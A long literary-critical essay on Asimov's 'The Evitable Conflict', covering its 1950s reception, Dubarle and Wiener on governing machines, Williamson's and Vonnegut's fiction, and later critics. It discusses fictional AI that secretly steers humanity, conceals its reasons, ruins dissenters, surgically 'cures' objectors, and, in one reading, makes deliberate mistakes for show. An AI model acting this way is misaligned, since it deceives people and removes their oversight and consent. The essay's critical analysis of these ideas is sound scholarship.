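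The idea that computers sap people's initiative gains ground in Asimov's fiction. In 1950 only the cranks of the Society for Humanity make this complaint. In 1974 the Machines themselves believe it, in 1975 Noreen makes it her main argument, and in *Robots and Empire* the Spacers are declining amid the comforts their robots provide. Yet Asimov made fun of the same fear in his essay on personal computers, where he imagined ancient Egyptian architects grumbling that the first measuring rods would make builders forget how to judge a distance by eye.

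## What readers and writers of the 1950s made of it

The first reviewers of *I, Robot* wrote very little about government by machine. The fullest arguments about it in those years came from a French friar writing in a newspaper, an American mathematician who replied to him in a book, and two novelists who imagined similar machines and liked them much less than Calvin did.

### Polls, letters and reviews

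Readers of *Astounding* could vote on every story. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Analog Readers Poll*, Campbell began the Analytical Laboratory in 1938 as a monthly poll to decide which writer would get a bonus. Author Wars' *The Analytical Laboratory* lists the results for May 1950 in the August issue, so the results for "The Evitable Conflict", published in June, were due to appear in September. A story's score was its average place in readers' rankings, so a lower score was better. If half the voters put a story first and half put it third, it scored 2.00, the same as if everybody had put it second. The score measured how much readers liked a story, but not whether they agreed with Calvin or with Byerley.

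Letters to the magazine's column, "Brass Tacks", often served much the same purpose as the poll. Rogers (1964), in *A Requiem For Astounding*, a fan's history of the magazine, describes a joke letter of November 1948 in which Richard Hoen reviewed the November 1949 issue. Hoen ranked its imaginary stories, compared one with its author's earlier work and praised the artists. Campbell liked this so much that he got the authors to write most of the issue. A parody is good evidence of what readers expected such a letter to contain, and this one contains no argument about a story's politics. The column is also a filtered sample, since an editor chose what to print. Moskowitz, in *Doorway Into Time*, describes Campbell as able to set the direction of the whole field.

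Reviewers liked *I, Robot* but said little about what it meant. Groff Conklin, in the April 1951 *Galaxy*, called it "continuously fascinating" and recommended it without reservation. John S. Harris wrote in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that if science fiction had any practical value, it was in stories like these. An anonymous reviewer in *Startling Stories* admitted being left cold by "the whole robot-idea" but found the book excellent reading. *The New York Times* called it an exciting science thriller. Author Wars' *I, Robot* records that Frederik Pohl also reviewed it, in the April 1951 *Super Science Stories*. Pohl was hardly neutral, since he had printed the first robot story as an editor in 1940 and had since become Asimov's agent.

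None of those verdicts mentions the Machines, though each is only a sentence or two long and the full columns may have said more. Conklin did notice the politics in a story about automation two years later, when he called Vonnegut's *Player Piano* a "biting" and "very effectively understated anti-Utopia", also in *Galaxy*. Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, the editors of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, praised Vonnegut for studying human problems in a "mechanistically 'ideal' society". Reviewers evidently recognized the theme when a whole novel was about it, but in *I, Robot* it appears in the last of nine stories, after stories about a robot nursemaid, a lost robot and a mind-reading robot.

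The reviewers' idea of their job also mattered. The introduction to Knight's *In Search of Wonder*, a 1956 collection of criticism, explains that a reviewer tells a periodical's readers whether they will want a book, while a critic tries to judge its lasting place. It classes Conklin as a reviewer.

Multivac was even easier to overlook. *Earth Is Room Enough* (1957) reprinted "Franchise" and "Jokester" among fifteen other pieces, and *Nine Tomorrows* (1959) included "All the Troubles of the World" and "The Last Question" with seven stories on other subjects. A reviewer with a few hundred words for either collection had no particular reason to connect the computers in different stories, especially since Asimov had not described them consistently.

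*Astounding* also asked its readers to name the best science fiction books of all time. The Science Fiction Awards Database reproduces the 1952 results in *The Twenty-Eight All-Time Best SF Books* and the 1956 results in *The Twenty-six All-Time Best SF Books*. Several of the books are about people whose lives someone else arranges.

| Book | Who arranges people's lives | Place in 1952 (of 28) | Place in 1956 (of 26) |
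|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur C. Clarke, *Childhood's End* | Benevolent aliens | Not yet published | 9 |
| George Orwell, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | A party dictatorship | 17 | 10 |
| Isaac Asimov, the *Foundation* trilogy | A hidden group of planners | 15 | 12 |
| Aldous Huxley, *Brave New World* | Controllers who condition people to be content | 22 | 15 |
| Jack Williamson, *The Humanoids* | Protective robots | 27 | 19 |
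| Isaac Asimov, *I, Robot* | The Machines, in the last story | 23 | 21 |
| Kurt Vonnegut, *Player Piano* | A computer and the managers it serves | Not listed | Not listed |

All five books that appear in both polls rose, and *I, Robot* rose least. The lists show that the magazine's readers liked stories about contented, managed people but did not consider *I, Robot* the outstanding one. They don't establish that readers had turned against the Machines, because people vote for a book for many reasons and the two-place gap between Asimov and Williamson may reflect only a few ballots.

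### Rulers the readers had already met

Readers of *Astounding* that winter were familiar with hidden benevolent rulers. In November 1949 the magazine began serializing both Robert Heinlein's "Gulf" and the last of Asimov's *Foundation* serials. Heinlein's supermen work in secret to stop mankind from destroying itself, and they assassinate people when that serves their aim. Rogers calls them "ruthlessly benevolent" and remarks that people only later made a fashion of citing the story as proof that Heinlein was authoritarian.

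Asimov's serial comes even closer to what Calvin describes. A secret Second Foundation guides the history of the galaxy, and the people it guides resent being puppets and set out to destroy it. The planners let them find and defeat a decoy, which restores their confidence and allows the guidance to continue. Calvin gives nearly the same reason for the Machines' silence, saying that people would be unhappier if they knew. Asimov had used the idea months before he gave it to the Machines, and readers who had accepted secret guidance by human planners may not have found guidance by robots very new. This is a guess, but a better one than that they missed the point.

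Readers also had some technical preparation. *Astounding Science Fact*, a list of the magazine's articles, includes E. L. Locke's "Cybernetics" in September 1949, Campbell's editorial "Digital Computer" that December and J. J. Coupling's "How To Build a Thinking Machine" in August 1950. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the new study of control and communication in animals and machines, and named it in a 1948 book.

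### Dubarle's machine for governing

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who wrote about science and philosophy, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. He asked readers to imagine a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather information about production and markets, combine it with what is known of average human psychology, and calculate how a situation would most probably develop. A state might extend the method to every political decision, and Dubarle thought the task would look simpler under a single government for the whole planet. His description fits Asimov's Machines fairly well and was published eighteen months before the story, though nothing suggests that Asimov had seen it.

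Dubarle based his account of power on game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann had recently developed. He argued that politics is a game with many players, and that a state with such a machine would be the best informed of them. It could offer every other player a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. For example, a factory owner might earn 100 by following the plan and 120 by ignoring it. A state that foresees this can place a rival next door, so that ignoring the plan earns nothing. The owner then follows the plan without being ordered to. Vrasayana's iodine plant goes bankrupt in this way.

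Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. One obstacle was the volume of information. The other was that the rules of the human game keep changing, partly because players react to the results. He pointed to the Gallup Poll's failure to predict Truman's victory a few weeks earlier. He could see prediction becoming stable only if most players were ignorant, so that a skilled player could exploit them, or were willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few.

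The world of "The Evitable Conflict" satisfies both conditions, since people follow the Machines willingly and don't know what the Machines are doing. Calvin sees this as tact, while Dubarle saw it as a likely drawback of the whole scheme. He warned that such a world state might secure the "statistical happiness of the masses" through deliberate injustice, and that any clear-minded person would find it worse than hell. He recommended that teams working on cybernetics include some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

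### Wiener's reply

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and agreed that it described a danger, but he thought the danger came from people. He feared that one group would use such a machine to increase its control over everyone else. He also feared that leaders would govern without a machine, using techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He did not think the machine could take control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude to have purposes of its own.

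Norbert Wiener thought people were protected from domination by machines for the moment because machines could not deal with the great range of things human beings might do. A machine could dominate a society only if individual differences had almost disappeared. He had also argued in *Cybernetics* that good social statistics need long runs of data collected under nearly constant conditions, which societies seldom provide. This difficulty applies to Asimov's Machines, whose ten years of data come from an economy that they are constantly changing.

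Wiener worried about people using machines to dominate others. In Asimov's story nobody can do this, because the First Law forbids it and no engineer can get inside the Machines to alter them. That large assumption rules out the most likely abuse from the start. Even so, Wiener's danger appears in Byerley's plan to ban the Society for Humanity. If Congress agreed to it, human beings alone would be responsible for the loss of liberty.

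Wiener also warned that a machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, like the charm in W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a couple's wish for money through compensation for their son's death. If the machine can learn, it may not decide as its owners would have. Wiener therefore thought people should not let any machine decide their conduct until they had examined the laws by which it acts and found them acceptable. The Machines fail this test, since Silver says they are ten designs removed from anything a mathematician can follow. Asimov's answer is that the Three Laws survive all ten steps. Wiener would presumably have asked how Silver knew this, and whether the tenth brain interpreted "harm" as the mathematicians had.

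### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding*, July 1947) starts from a rule very similar to the First Law. Small black robots called humanoids exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They reach the town where a man named Underhill sells cruder robots and offer everybody free service. People sign over their property in exchange, and Underhill's business fails.

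The humanoids keep their promise completely. They cook and clean, and they stop Underhill's wife from cooking because kitchens contain knives and fire. They shave Underhill because he might cut himself, and they fit the house with doors that only a humanoid can open. His daughter gives up the violin because they play better than she ever will. His lodger, Sledge, invented them on another planet after a war almost wiped out its people. He made their directive impossible to alter so that no one could turn them into weapons, then found that he couldn't alter it either. When his attempt to destroy their central brain fails, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful. Underhill hastily assures them that he is happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is "nothing left to do".

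Williamson accepts much of what Calvin promises. His humanoids don't lie and aren't greedy, they prevent war, and nobody goes hungry. But he rejects the belief that a machine designed only to prevent harm will stop before it goes too far.

The humanoids apply their rule to each individual, as the original First Law did, while Calvin has the Machines apply it to humanity. This change of wording does not secure people's freedom, though her version seems to leave them much freer because planning the production of steel and yeast doesn't require controlling how anyone shaves. If one person in a million dies each year in a cooking accident, a ban on home cooking would save 3,300 lives a year among Calvin's 3.3 billion people. A law that counts only injuries would favour the ban whether it protects each person or humanity as a whole. The Machines must leave home cooking alone either because they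 lack the means to interfere or because they count frustration as a harm.

The humanoids also count unhappiness as a harm, which makes them worse. They treat a discontented man as injured and cure him with surgery. The Machines, if Calvin is right, prevent discontent by keeping people from learning why they might feel it. Their method is far gentler, but both the humanoids and the Machines deal with objections by making sure nobody continues to hold them.

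Rogers notes that the sequel to Williamson's "With Folded Hands", a three-part serial that became *The Humanoids*, got the cover of *Astounding* in March 1948. The magazine never put any of the stories in *I, Robot* on its cover. Williamson later explained in an interview that he wrote "With Folded Hands" when the atomic bomb was new and he felt that well-meant inventions might end in disaster. Much later, he decided that the story's emotional force came from his childhood on remote ranches, where people he loved had overprotected him.

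### *Player Piano*

Kurt Vonnegut worked in public relations for General Electric after the war, and in 1949 he saw a computer-operated machine there that cut rotor blades for jet engines. *Player Piano* (1952), his first novel, extends this kind of automation to the whole United States. During a third world war, managers and engineers learned to run factories almost without workers. Ten years after that war, a computer called EPICAC XIV fills part of Carlsbad Caverns in New Mexico. It decides how many refrigerators, dinner plates and television sets the country will have and what they will cost. It also decides how many engineers and managers the country needs, and what test scores will separate useful people from useless ones. Those who score too low can join the army or a public works corps that fills holes in roads.

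EPICAC's work on production resembles that of the Machines, but Vonnegut is interested in its effect on jobs. One engineer invents a device that does his own job, and the personnel machines then have no place for him. A machinist named Rudy Hertz once let engineers record the movements of his hands at a lathe, and the recording has replaced him and his fellow workers. Hertz never had to explain his skill, so the engineers avoided the difficulty that Asimov's Mackenzie had with cotton buyers. But the method works only while the job stays the same, because the tape repeats the same cuts even when a piece of metal is unusually hard.

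Vonnegut accepts that the machines provide plenty, and the people who have lost their work live in mass-produced houses full of appliances. But he denies that goods can make up for not being needed. A visiting foreign ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, keeps mistaking ordinary citizens for slaves, and near the end he asks an official to find out from EPICAC "what people are for". In 1973 Vonnegut told *Playboy* that he saw nothing vicious in letting "a little clicking box" make the decisions, but that he was sorry for people whose self-respect depended on their work.

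This objection applies only partly to the Machines. Asimov's 2052 has plenty of work, and the Tropics are short of labour. The people who complain are industrialists who have become office-boys to a computer, whereas in *Player Piano* managers do very well and machinists suffer. Vonnegut is closer to Wiener, whom one of his characters cites by name. Wiener had written that the automatic machine was the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competed with it would have to accept a slave's terms. EPICAC makes an existing class of people secure, and they find its answers convenient, but it has no plans for mankind.

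The rebels in Vonnegut's novel riot and smash the machines of Ilium, New York, including useful ones. Before the army has retaken the town, some of the same people are happily repairing the wreckage. Williamson's inventor also fails to stop the machines, and Byerley never tries. Only Vonnegut suggests that people might rebuild the system because they enjoy the work.

### The bomb and the hope of world government

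Calvin's "how wonderful" makes sense only if the alternative is war, which was easy to believe in 1950. President Truman had announced the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949, and in January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Asimov finished the story around that time.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters to her argument. If the risk of atomic war is 2 per cent a year, the chance of one over fifty years is about 64 per cent, but if the yearly risk is a tenth of one per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. Someone who believes the higher estimate might give up a good deal of freedom to a planner who could abolish the danger, while someone who believes the lower one would want to know much more about the planner.

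Many respectable people had already accepted a bargain of this kind in politics, so a World Co-ordinator was not an outlandish figure to put in a magazine. In *The Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945, Albert Einstein wrote that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but feared "still more the coming of another war or wars." A Gallup poll the next year found that most Americans favoured turning the United Nations into a world government that would control all armed forces, including their own. In 1949 more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation an aim of American policy.

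Readers could support Einstein's plan without supporting Calvin's, though. Einstein wanted a written constitution and a government with power over military matters, and most American federalists also wanted a limited body whose laws people could read. The Machines, by contrast, control production and act in secret. Many Americans distrusted even open economic planning. In 1945, *Reader's Digest* had published a condensed version of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's attack on such planning, which reached a huge audience.

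The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made the best-known case against the federalists in "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949). He argued that a constitution cannot create the loyalty that governments depend on. Peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had formed a community because they feared one another. In Asimov's story, prosperity unites the regions. The Machines have made each region's living depend on the others, so the regions stay together without much affection, as Szegeczowska's bitterness about the North suggests. Niebuhr did not think economic ties were strong enough to hold a world government together, and the Machines' need to suppress even a small society of opponents rather supports him.

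Support for world government was also fading. The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, just after the issue with "The Evitable Conflict" left the newsstands, and several state legislatures withdrew resolutions they had passed in favour of world government. American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other in Korea when *I, Robot* reached reviewers early in 1951. The book depicted a future in which its readers' grandchildren would share an economic plan.

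No reader of 1950 is on record as saying that fear of the bomb had persuaded them to agree with Calvin about the Machines. Reger's link between Asimov's regions and the United Nations is a reasonable interpretation, but it dates from 2025. The idea that such readers found the Machines a comfort is also an interpretation, and the one review that connects the book with the bomb suggests the opposite. *The New York Times* thought *I, Robot* could be fun for people whose nerves the atomic age had not already rubbed raw.

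## What later critics say about the computers' benevolence

The first reviewers of *I, Robot* did not ask whether people should welcome the Machines. Academic critics took up the question in the 1970s, and by 1980 one was arguing that Asimov had described a tyranny without noticing.

### Whether the ending is a happy one

Calvin wins her argument with Byerley, and many readers have taken her opinion for Asimov's own. In 1977 Patricia Warrick, a scholar of machines in science fiction, treated *I, Robot* as the standard example of robots "who are benign in their attitude toward humans". Reger also reads Calvin's "how wonderful" as Asimov's view. Even Gorman Beauchamp, the Machines' harshest critic, calls her Asimov's spokeswoman in *The Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Robots* (1980).

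There is good evidence for this. Asimov said that he fell in love with Calvin over time. Diane Andrews Henningfeld's *Critical Essay on I, Robot* (2009) points out that he gave her the qualities he most admired, such as a clear mind, capacity for hard work and commitment to the greater good. He also let her speak again after the story ends. In the book's closing passage, she tells the reporter, without getting a reply, that she has watched robots from the beginning "to the end, when they stand between mankind and destruction."

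Asimov could be fond of Calvin without agreeing with her, and he did not always let her trust robots. Donald Palumbo's *Reiterated Plots and Themes in the Robot Novels* (2000) describes "Robot Dreams" (1986), in which a robot dreams that the only law is for robots to protect their own existence. Calvin destroys it immediately. In the 1950 story, she had welcomed a change in the First Law that she only guessed had happened. She isn't flatly inconsistent, because the dream's law leaves out human beings altogether, while the Machines' law still protects them as a group. But her trust in robots depends on the Laws, and no one can inspect the Laws inside a Machine.

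Joseph Patrouch complained in 1974 that nobody leaves an Asimov story convinced of having "lived for a little while with real people". Even if he is right, Calvin does not necessarily speak for Asimov. Thinly drawn characters can still disagree, and Asimov gave Byerley's "How horrible!" as much emphasis as Calvin's reply.

Beauchamp thinks Asimov may have half agreed with Byerley. After Calvin's last speech, the fire behind its quartz screen goes out and "only a curl of smoke was left to indicate its place." Beauchamp links this fire to the one Prometheus gave mankind, and takes its going out to mean that people are no longer the dominant species. That is a lot to infer from one fire, especially one already behind a screen, and a dying fire is an ordinary way to end a long evening's talk. Still, Asimov could have stopped at Calvin's triumphant line, and he chose a gloomier image. The magazine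 version ends with the smoke, but the later book version continues to Calvin's farewell and so favours her slightly more.

In 1976, Maxine Moore related the robot stories to Protestant Calvinism, which holds that God has settled in advance who will be saved. She argued that programming leaves robots and people alike with "an illusion of free will". The comparison fits "The Evitable Conflict" surprisingly well. The Calvinist God knows beforehand that people will sin, and their sins don't upset his plan. The Machines likewise know how far each manager will disobey, and they allow for it. But they predict this from the manager's record, so unlike God, they can be wrong about someone who behaves in a new way.

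A March 2026 Deseret News magazine article takes the simplest view, that Asimov stops after Byerley's "horrible" and Calvin's "wonderful" and leaves readers to choose. That reading explains why Calvin begins her answer with "Perhaps". It also fits Asimov's 1976 remark that writers don't always believe the point of their stories. But the two sides aren't equal, because Calvin explains the evidence and Byerley only recoils from her explanation. The ending is happy if she is right about the Machines and if people can do without a say in their future. Asimov gives much more support for the first condition than for the second.

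### "The mother of tyranny"

Beauchamp accepts that the Machines mean well, but his main charge is that this is beside the point, because the issue is whether people are free. The dictators in Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also mean well, and they keep people content by depriving them of individuality. He writes, "Benevolence, like necessity, is the mother of tyranny." He finds the Machines more frightening than Frankenstein's monster because they are more plausible.

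Beauchamp's best evidence is Calvin's claim that the First Law now protects humanity rather than each person. He argues that a ruler who serves an abstraction can justify any cruelty to actual people, as the defenders of a faith once justified torture and slaughter. He compares the change with George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, in which the pigs secretly amend the animals' rule of equality in their own favour. He omits Calvin's assurance that a Machine may do only minimal harm, and then only to save a greater number. In fairness he should have mentioned it, but it doesn't rescue her argument, because the Machine decides what counts as minimal and nobody can appeal.

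Beauchamp is less convincing when he treats the members of the Society for Humanity as heroes. Byerley describes them as men who feel strong enough to decide "for themselves what is best for themselves", and Beauchamp concludes that any reader who believes in democracy must side with them. But these men run factories and farming combines, so they also decide what is best for their workers. None of them asks for a vote on the Machines. A reader can defend their right to organize, and object to their secret punishment, without wanting them back in charge. Beauchamp's comparison with Huxley also goes too far. Huxley's state conditions people's minds from infancy, while the people of 2052 still think what they like, and their managers can ignore the Machines' advice.

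James Gunn, another early critic of Asimov, noticed that Asimov had once joked about this kind of paternalism. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), the detective Elijah Baley says sarcastically that a robot must not hurt anyone unless it can prove that the hurt is for the person's ultimate good. Palumbo reports that Gunn recognized this remark in the Zeroth Law, which appeared three decades later. Baley's version may be more honest, because it includes the robot's need to find an excuse.

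Beauchamp also argues that the Laws contradict Asimov's claim that robots are only machines. If a robot does nothing beyond its programming, engineers can leave out harmful actions, and the First Law is unnecessary. If it needs a law to hold it back, it must have a will of its own. This argument leaves out accidents. A driverless warehouse truck has no will of its own, but it still needs a rule that makes it stop when somebody steps in front of it.

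Beauchamp has a stronger case with "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where Calvin says that robots resent taking orders from inferior beings and that only the First Law keeps them from killing the first person who tries to give them one. She doesn't say this about the Machines that plan the economy, which she describes as having no personality.

"Reason" (1941), another story Beauchamp discusses, bears more directly on the Machines. A robot called Cutie runs a station that beams energy to the Earth. It decides that its human makers are inferior, worships the energy converter and refuses all orders. It doesn't believe the Earth exists, yet it holds the beam perfectly steady because it thinks its god wants the dials to stay in balance. The station's two engineers are satisfied with this. Beauchamp objects that another robot might reason its way to a different god. The people of 2052 are in the same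 position as the engineers. They know the economy has flourished, but they can only guess at what the Machines are trying to do.

### Lem and the story as a forecast

In the preface to *Fantastyka i futurologia* ("Science Fiction and Futurology"; Lem, 1970), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem explained that he was searching science fiction for traces of what might really happen. He contrasted fiction, which he saw as an irresponsible game of the imagination, with futurology, the study of the future, in which researchers are responsible for their statements as in any science.

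The amount of material to search discouraged him. American publishers had released about 15,000 science fiction books in thirty years, and he calculated that these and the magazines came to between 3 and 3.5 million pages. He compared himself to someone writing a textbook of human anatomy while knowing only a little about the little toe, because he had read some 70,000 of those pages, or about 2 per cent.

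Lem counted the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" among the few ideas he thought valuable, both as forecasting and empirically. Yet he said he could forgive Asimov many things, but not the Three Laws, because they gave a false picture of what was possible. He thought Asimov had merely turned the old evil robot into one that engineers had forced to be good for ever. Lem argued that an intelligent being can revise its own aims, so a robot that could never do harm would have to be rather stupid.

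The two judgments are compatible. A society might well hand its economy to computers that nobody fully understands, whether or not anybody can build the Laws into them. Lem's objection to the Laws makes the theme more serious, because it removes the guarantee that lets Calvin be cheerful. A Machine intelligent enough to reinterpret the First Law for humanity's sake may also be able to reinterpret it for some other purpose.

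The story's specific predictions do badly by the standard Lem set for futurologists. Asimov gave the Earth 3.3 billion people in 2052, but the population reached that figure in the 1960s and has since more than doubled. He expected four giant public computers, whereas there are now billions of small ones, most of them privately owned. He better predicted the growth of dependence on computers. Deseret News observes that AI now helps to screen job applicants, manage supply chains, detect fraud and set grocery prices, and that computers don't govern the economy but it could not function without them. Nobody decided on this dependence all at once, and the Eastern Region's yeast industry grew in the same way.

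### Whose interests the Laws serve

Alessandro Portelli's 1980 essay "The Three Laws of Robotics" gave the discussion a political turn. According to Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts*, Portelli read the Laws as Asimov's answer to an old tradition that treats science as a violation of nature. In this reading, the Laws are meant to show that robots, and machines in general, are human products that people can fully control. Portelli also held that the Laws express a social ideology. These claims raise the question of which people control the machines.

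In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant on information technology, is unexpectedly generous to the Laws, which he considers egalitarian compared with real computer systems. The Laws put no class of human beings above any other. Even a robot's owner gets no special protection, and a stranger can countermand the owner's orders. By contrast, an organization that pays for a real system shapes it for its own benefit and considers users mainly because that improves the return on its investment.

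The stories are less egalitarian than the wording. U.S. Robots usually leases its robots and never sells them, so that it can withdraw old models after 25 years at most. It also adjusts the Laws when they get in the way of work. Speedy's Third Law in "Runaround" is unusually strong because Speedy is expensive. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep pulling workers out of mild gamma radiation that the job requires, so officials obtain some robots whose First Law doesn't forbid them to stand by while people come to harm.

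Clarke explains why that is dangerous. A robot could drop a heavy weight over someone's head, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then be free to let it fall. The workers' employers accept this danger to avoid a delay. So people with enough influence can weaken the Laws' equal protection when they find it inconvenient.

Several critics have noticed that robots in these stories also resemble slaves. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, and Calvin says that the First Law makes a robot "slavish". The Three Laws match what a slaveholder might want, in the same order: a slave who is harmless, obeys, and takes care of the slaveholder's property. On this reading, the Machines reverse the relationship, because they no longer have to obey. Yet they keep much of the old order. Firms still have owners, workers still move to wherever the plan needs them, and none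 of the power that the Machines take from a few disloyal managers goes to those managers' employees.

The Machines could raise everyone's income by a tenth and leave each person's share of the total unchanged without violating the First Law, unless inequality counted as harm. This weakens the case for calling them servants of humanity. Clarke warned that a robot-based economy without "equitable adjustments" might meet a considerable backlash. In Asimov's story, the backlash comes from industrialists who have kept most of what they had.

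### The distant bureaucrat

Critics who dislike the Machines usually object to how much power they hold. Reger shows that Asimov had few objections to concentrated power as such. In his 1987 editorial, Asimov replied to a patriotic reader who disliked stories that put the United States under a larger government. He chose the "distant bureaucrat" over the "neighborhood bully" and supported his choice with examples from history. The Greek city-states would not unite, so Macedon and then Rome conquered them. The nations of Europe fought until two superpowers overshadowed them. The thirteen American states gave up part of their sovereignty and prospered.

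Reger finds the same pattern of unification across Asimov's fiction. Regions replace nations, a world government replaces regions, and thousands of years later the planet Trantor brings the galaxy under one empire. Unity returns even after setbacks such as the split between Earth and its colonies in "Mother Earth" (1949).

Reger also records how much Asimov's confidence weakened. In 1975 Asimov called the United Nations "a rather despicable forum used for private nationalistic ambitions". In the *Foundation* stories of the 1940s, a colony of scientists preserves civilization after the first empire falls, but by the 1980s Asimov had turned their Foundation into a military power. In *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Golan Trevize has to choose who will rule the galaxy. He chooses the shared mind of Galaxia over the soldiers of the First Foundation and the mind-controllers of the Second, which Reger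 calls "twin forms of enlightened despotism".

Asimov's historical examples support a narrower conclusion than he drew. They show that divided peoples lose to larger ones, which is a reason to unite against an enemy. A world government has no foreign enemy, so it needs another justification. Asimov may have noticed this gap, because in *Foundation and Earth* Trevize finally defends Galaxia by saying that invaders may arrive from other galaxies. The examples also don't show how well a united people will live under its own rulers.

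The Multivac stories are a better test, but Reger's only example from them is "The Last Question", where the computer never governs. In three others, central rule fails or nearly fails because the world can't do without one computer for a month, because the centre works from invented figures, or because one man knows the computer's weak spot.

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake in joining everything together. Suppose that each of four separate regions has a 1 per cent chance of collapse in any year. At least one of them will collapse in about 4 per cent of years, but all four together only once in a hundred million. A single world system with the same 1 per cent risk collapses less often, once in a hundred years, and takes everyone with it. If the regions are equal in size, the average damage is the same in both cases. The difference is that three healthy regions can send food to the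 fourth. (This assumes that one region's collapse doesn't cause another's. Asimov's four Machines rely on one another's calculations, so they have much of the risk of a single system.)

Asimov's choice between bureaucrat and bully also omits some of the reasons people prefer a distant official. The official doesn't know them, bears no grudge, and has rules to follow and superiors who can overrule a decision. The Machines are distant, but they know every disobedient manager's habits and have no superior who can understand their work. When they ruined Rama Vrasayana's iodine plant, he had less chance of recognizing who was responsible than if a neighbourhood bully had done it.

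### Who belongs to humanity

Calvin says the Machines serve all humanity, but Clarke points out that a robot needs a definition of a human being, and that its makers could base one on skin colour, height or accent. Asimov used this idea in *Robots and Empire*, where robots on the planet Solaria recognize only people who speak with a Solarian accent as human. These robots can kill every visitor without breaking the First Law. Daneel and Giskard, the two robots who devise the Zeroth Law, see the danger and decide to count all members of *Homo sapiens* as human. The George robots in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" widen the definition to include themselves and then rank themselves first.

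In "The Evitable Conflict", humanity appears mainly as four officials, each of whom stands for hundreds of millions of people. Asimov reduced whole continents to a few familiar traits, making the East busy and crowded, for example, and Europe old and declining. These caricatures affect the argument because Byerley uses them to judge more than two billion people when he decides who might want to overthrow the Machines.

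The arrangement was also fairly generous for an American magazine of 1950. An African and a Chinese official hold the same rank as the Northerner, and the Tropics have a more hopeful future than Europe or the North. But the important conversation is between Byerley and Calvin, both Americans. Ching, who governs the East, where more than half of mankind lives, never hears Calvin's theory.

Madame Szegeczowska is the only woman among the four officials, and her region has the smallest population and the least prospect of growth. Asimov gave her some of the sharpest lines in the story. Her bitter remark about Europe and the North shows that she alone among the officials notices that a plan can serve humanity and still humble some people. But the story moves on, and Byerley treats the remark as more evidence about mercury.

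Calvin has attracted more criticism. William Touponce (1991) called her "little more than a stereotype", the cold woman scientist who gives up a family for a career, and Helen Merrick (2003) described her as "masquerading as a 'female man'". Henningfeld replies that Asimov never makes Calvin ridiculous and lets her grow old and more powerful in a profession that few people in 1950 would have imagined for a woman. She also argues from Asimov's later marriage to a doctor and scientist, but this is weak evidence about a character he created more than thirty years before.

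Both views of Susan Calvin have support in the stories. Asimov introduced her as "a frosty girl, plain and colorless", and he also made her the person world leaders consult. The stereotype does some harm to the debate about the Machines. In "Liar!", Asimov partly explained her coldness by a disappointment in love, which makes it easy to dismiss her preference for robots as bitterness. But the strength of her argument about war and famine doesn't depend on her sex or romantic history.

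Women are also at a disadvantage under Multivac. No woman can be the Voter in "Franchise", and in "All the Troubles of the World" the forecasts of wife-beating came late and still matter little to the Chairman. Multivac forecast what officials asked it to, and nothing suggests that it was hostile to women. But even a benevolent computer will miss what officials overlook if it depends on their questions.

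### Whether anyone could build such rules

Clarke read the stories as a long thought experiment in engineering. In two articles, he concluded that they show a designer could not rely on the Laws to control a powerful machine.

Part of the trouble is that words are imprecise. In "Risk" (1955), a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins the controls, because the robot is far stronger than a person. "Harm" and "humanity" are much vaguer than "firmly", and misunderstanding them would do more damage.

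The First Law also gives no way to compare risks, so somebody has to decide how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose a robot must leave either one person with a 90 per cent chance of a broken arm or another with a 1 per cent chance of death. If a death is as bad as 50 broken arms, the risk of death is smaller, equivalent to 0.5 broken arms against 0.9. If a death is as bad as 200 broken arms, the risk of death is more than twice as large as the other.

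A robot may also do harm without knowing it. Clarke's example comes from *The Naked Sun* (1957), in which one robot can put a chemical in a glass of milk and another can serve it, neither knowing that it is poisoning anyone. The same could happen among the four Machines. One might reroute a cargo and another might approve a new plant, each for good reasons, and together they could unintentionally starve a town.

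Clarke tried to write down the additional rules that Asimov's robots seem to follow. A robot must not act unless the Laws govern its actions, must do the job it was built for, and must obey robots placed above it. It also must not help to design a robot that is free of the Laws. Clarke called this last rule the Procreation Law. It is the rule the Machines most need, because each came out of ten successive designs and machines did most of the designing. But someone would still have to check that the fifth brain had obeyed the rule when it calculated the sixth, and Silver says that no human can.

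He also wanted controls on a system, and further controls to audit the first ones. He noted that in a democracy even the most senior authority must answer to some other body, as the branches of government and the voters check one another. He worried, too, about changing values. A machine's definition of harm may be spread throughout its design, so that a later generation with different values can't replace it. The people of 2052 may not notice this problem yet, because their Machines are little more than ten years old, but their grandchildren might.

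Clarke reads the Machines' errors differently from Calvin. He calls them "artificial stupidity", deliberate mistakes that encourage people to think robots are fallible and humans still have a part to play. This would explain the layoffs at Tientsin, which don't fit Calvin's theory. It explains the other cases less well, since mistakes made only for show could harm anyone. The mistakes also failed to reassure people, since they sent the World Co-ordinator on a tour of the planet.

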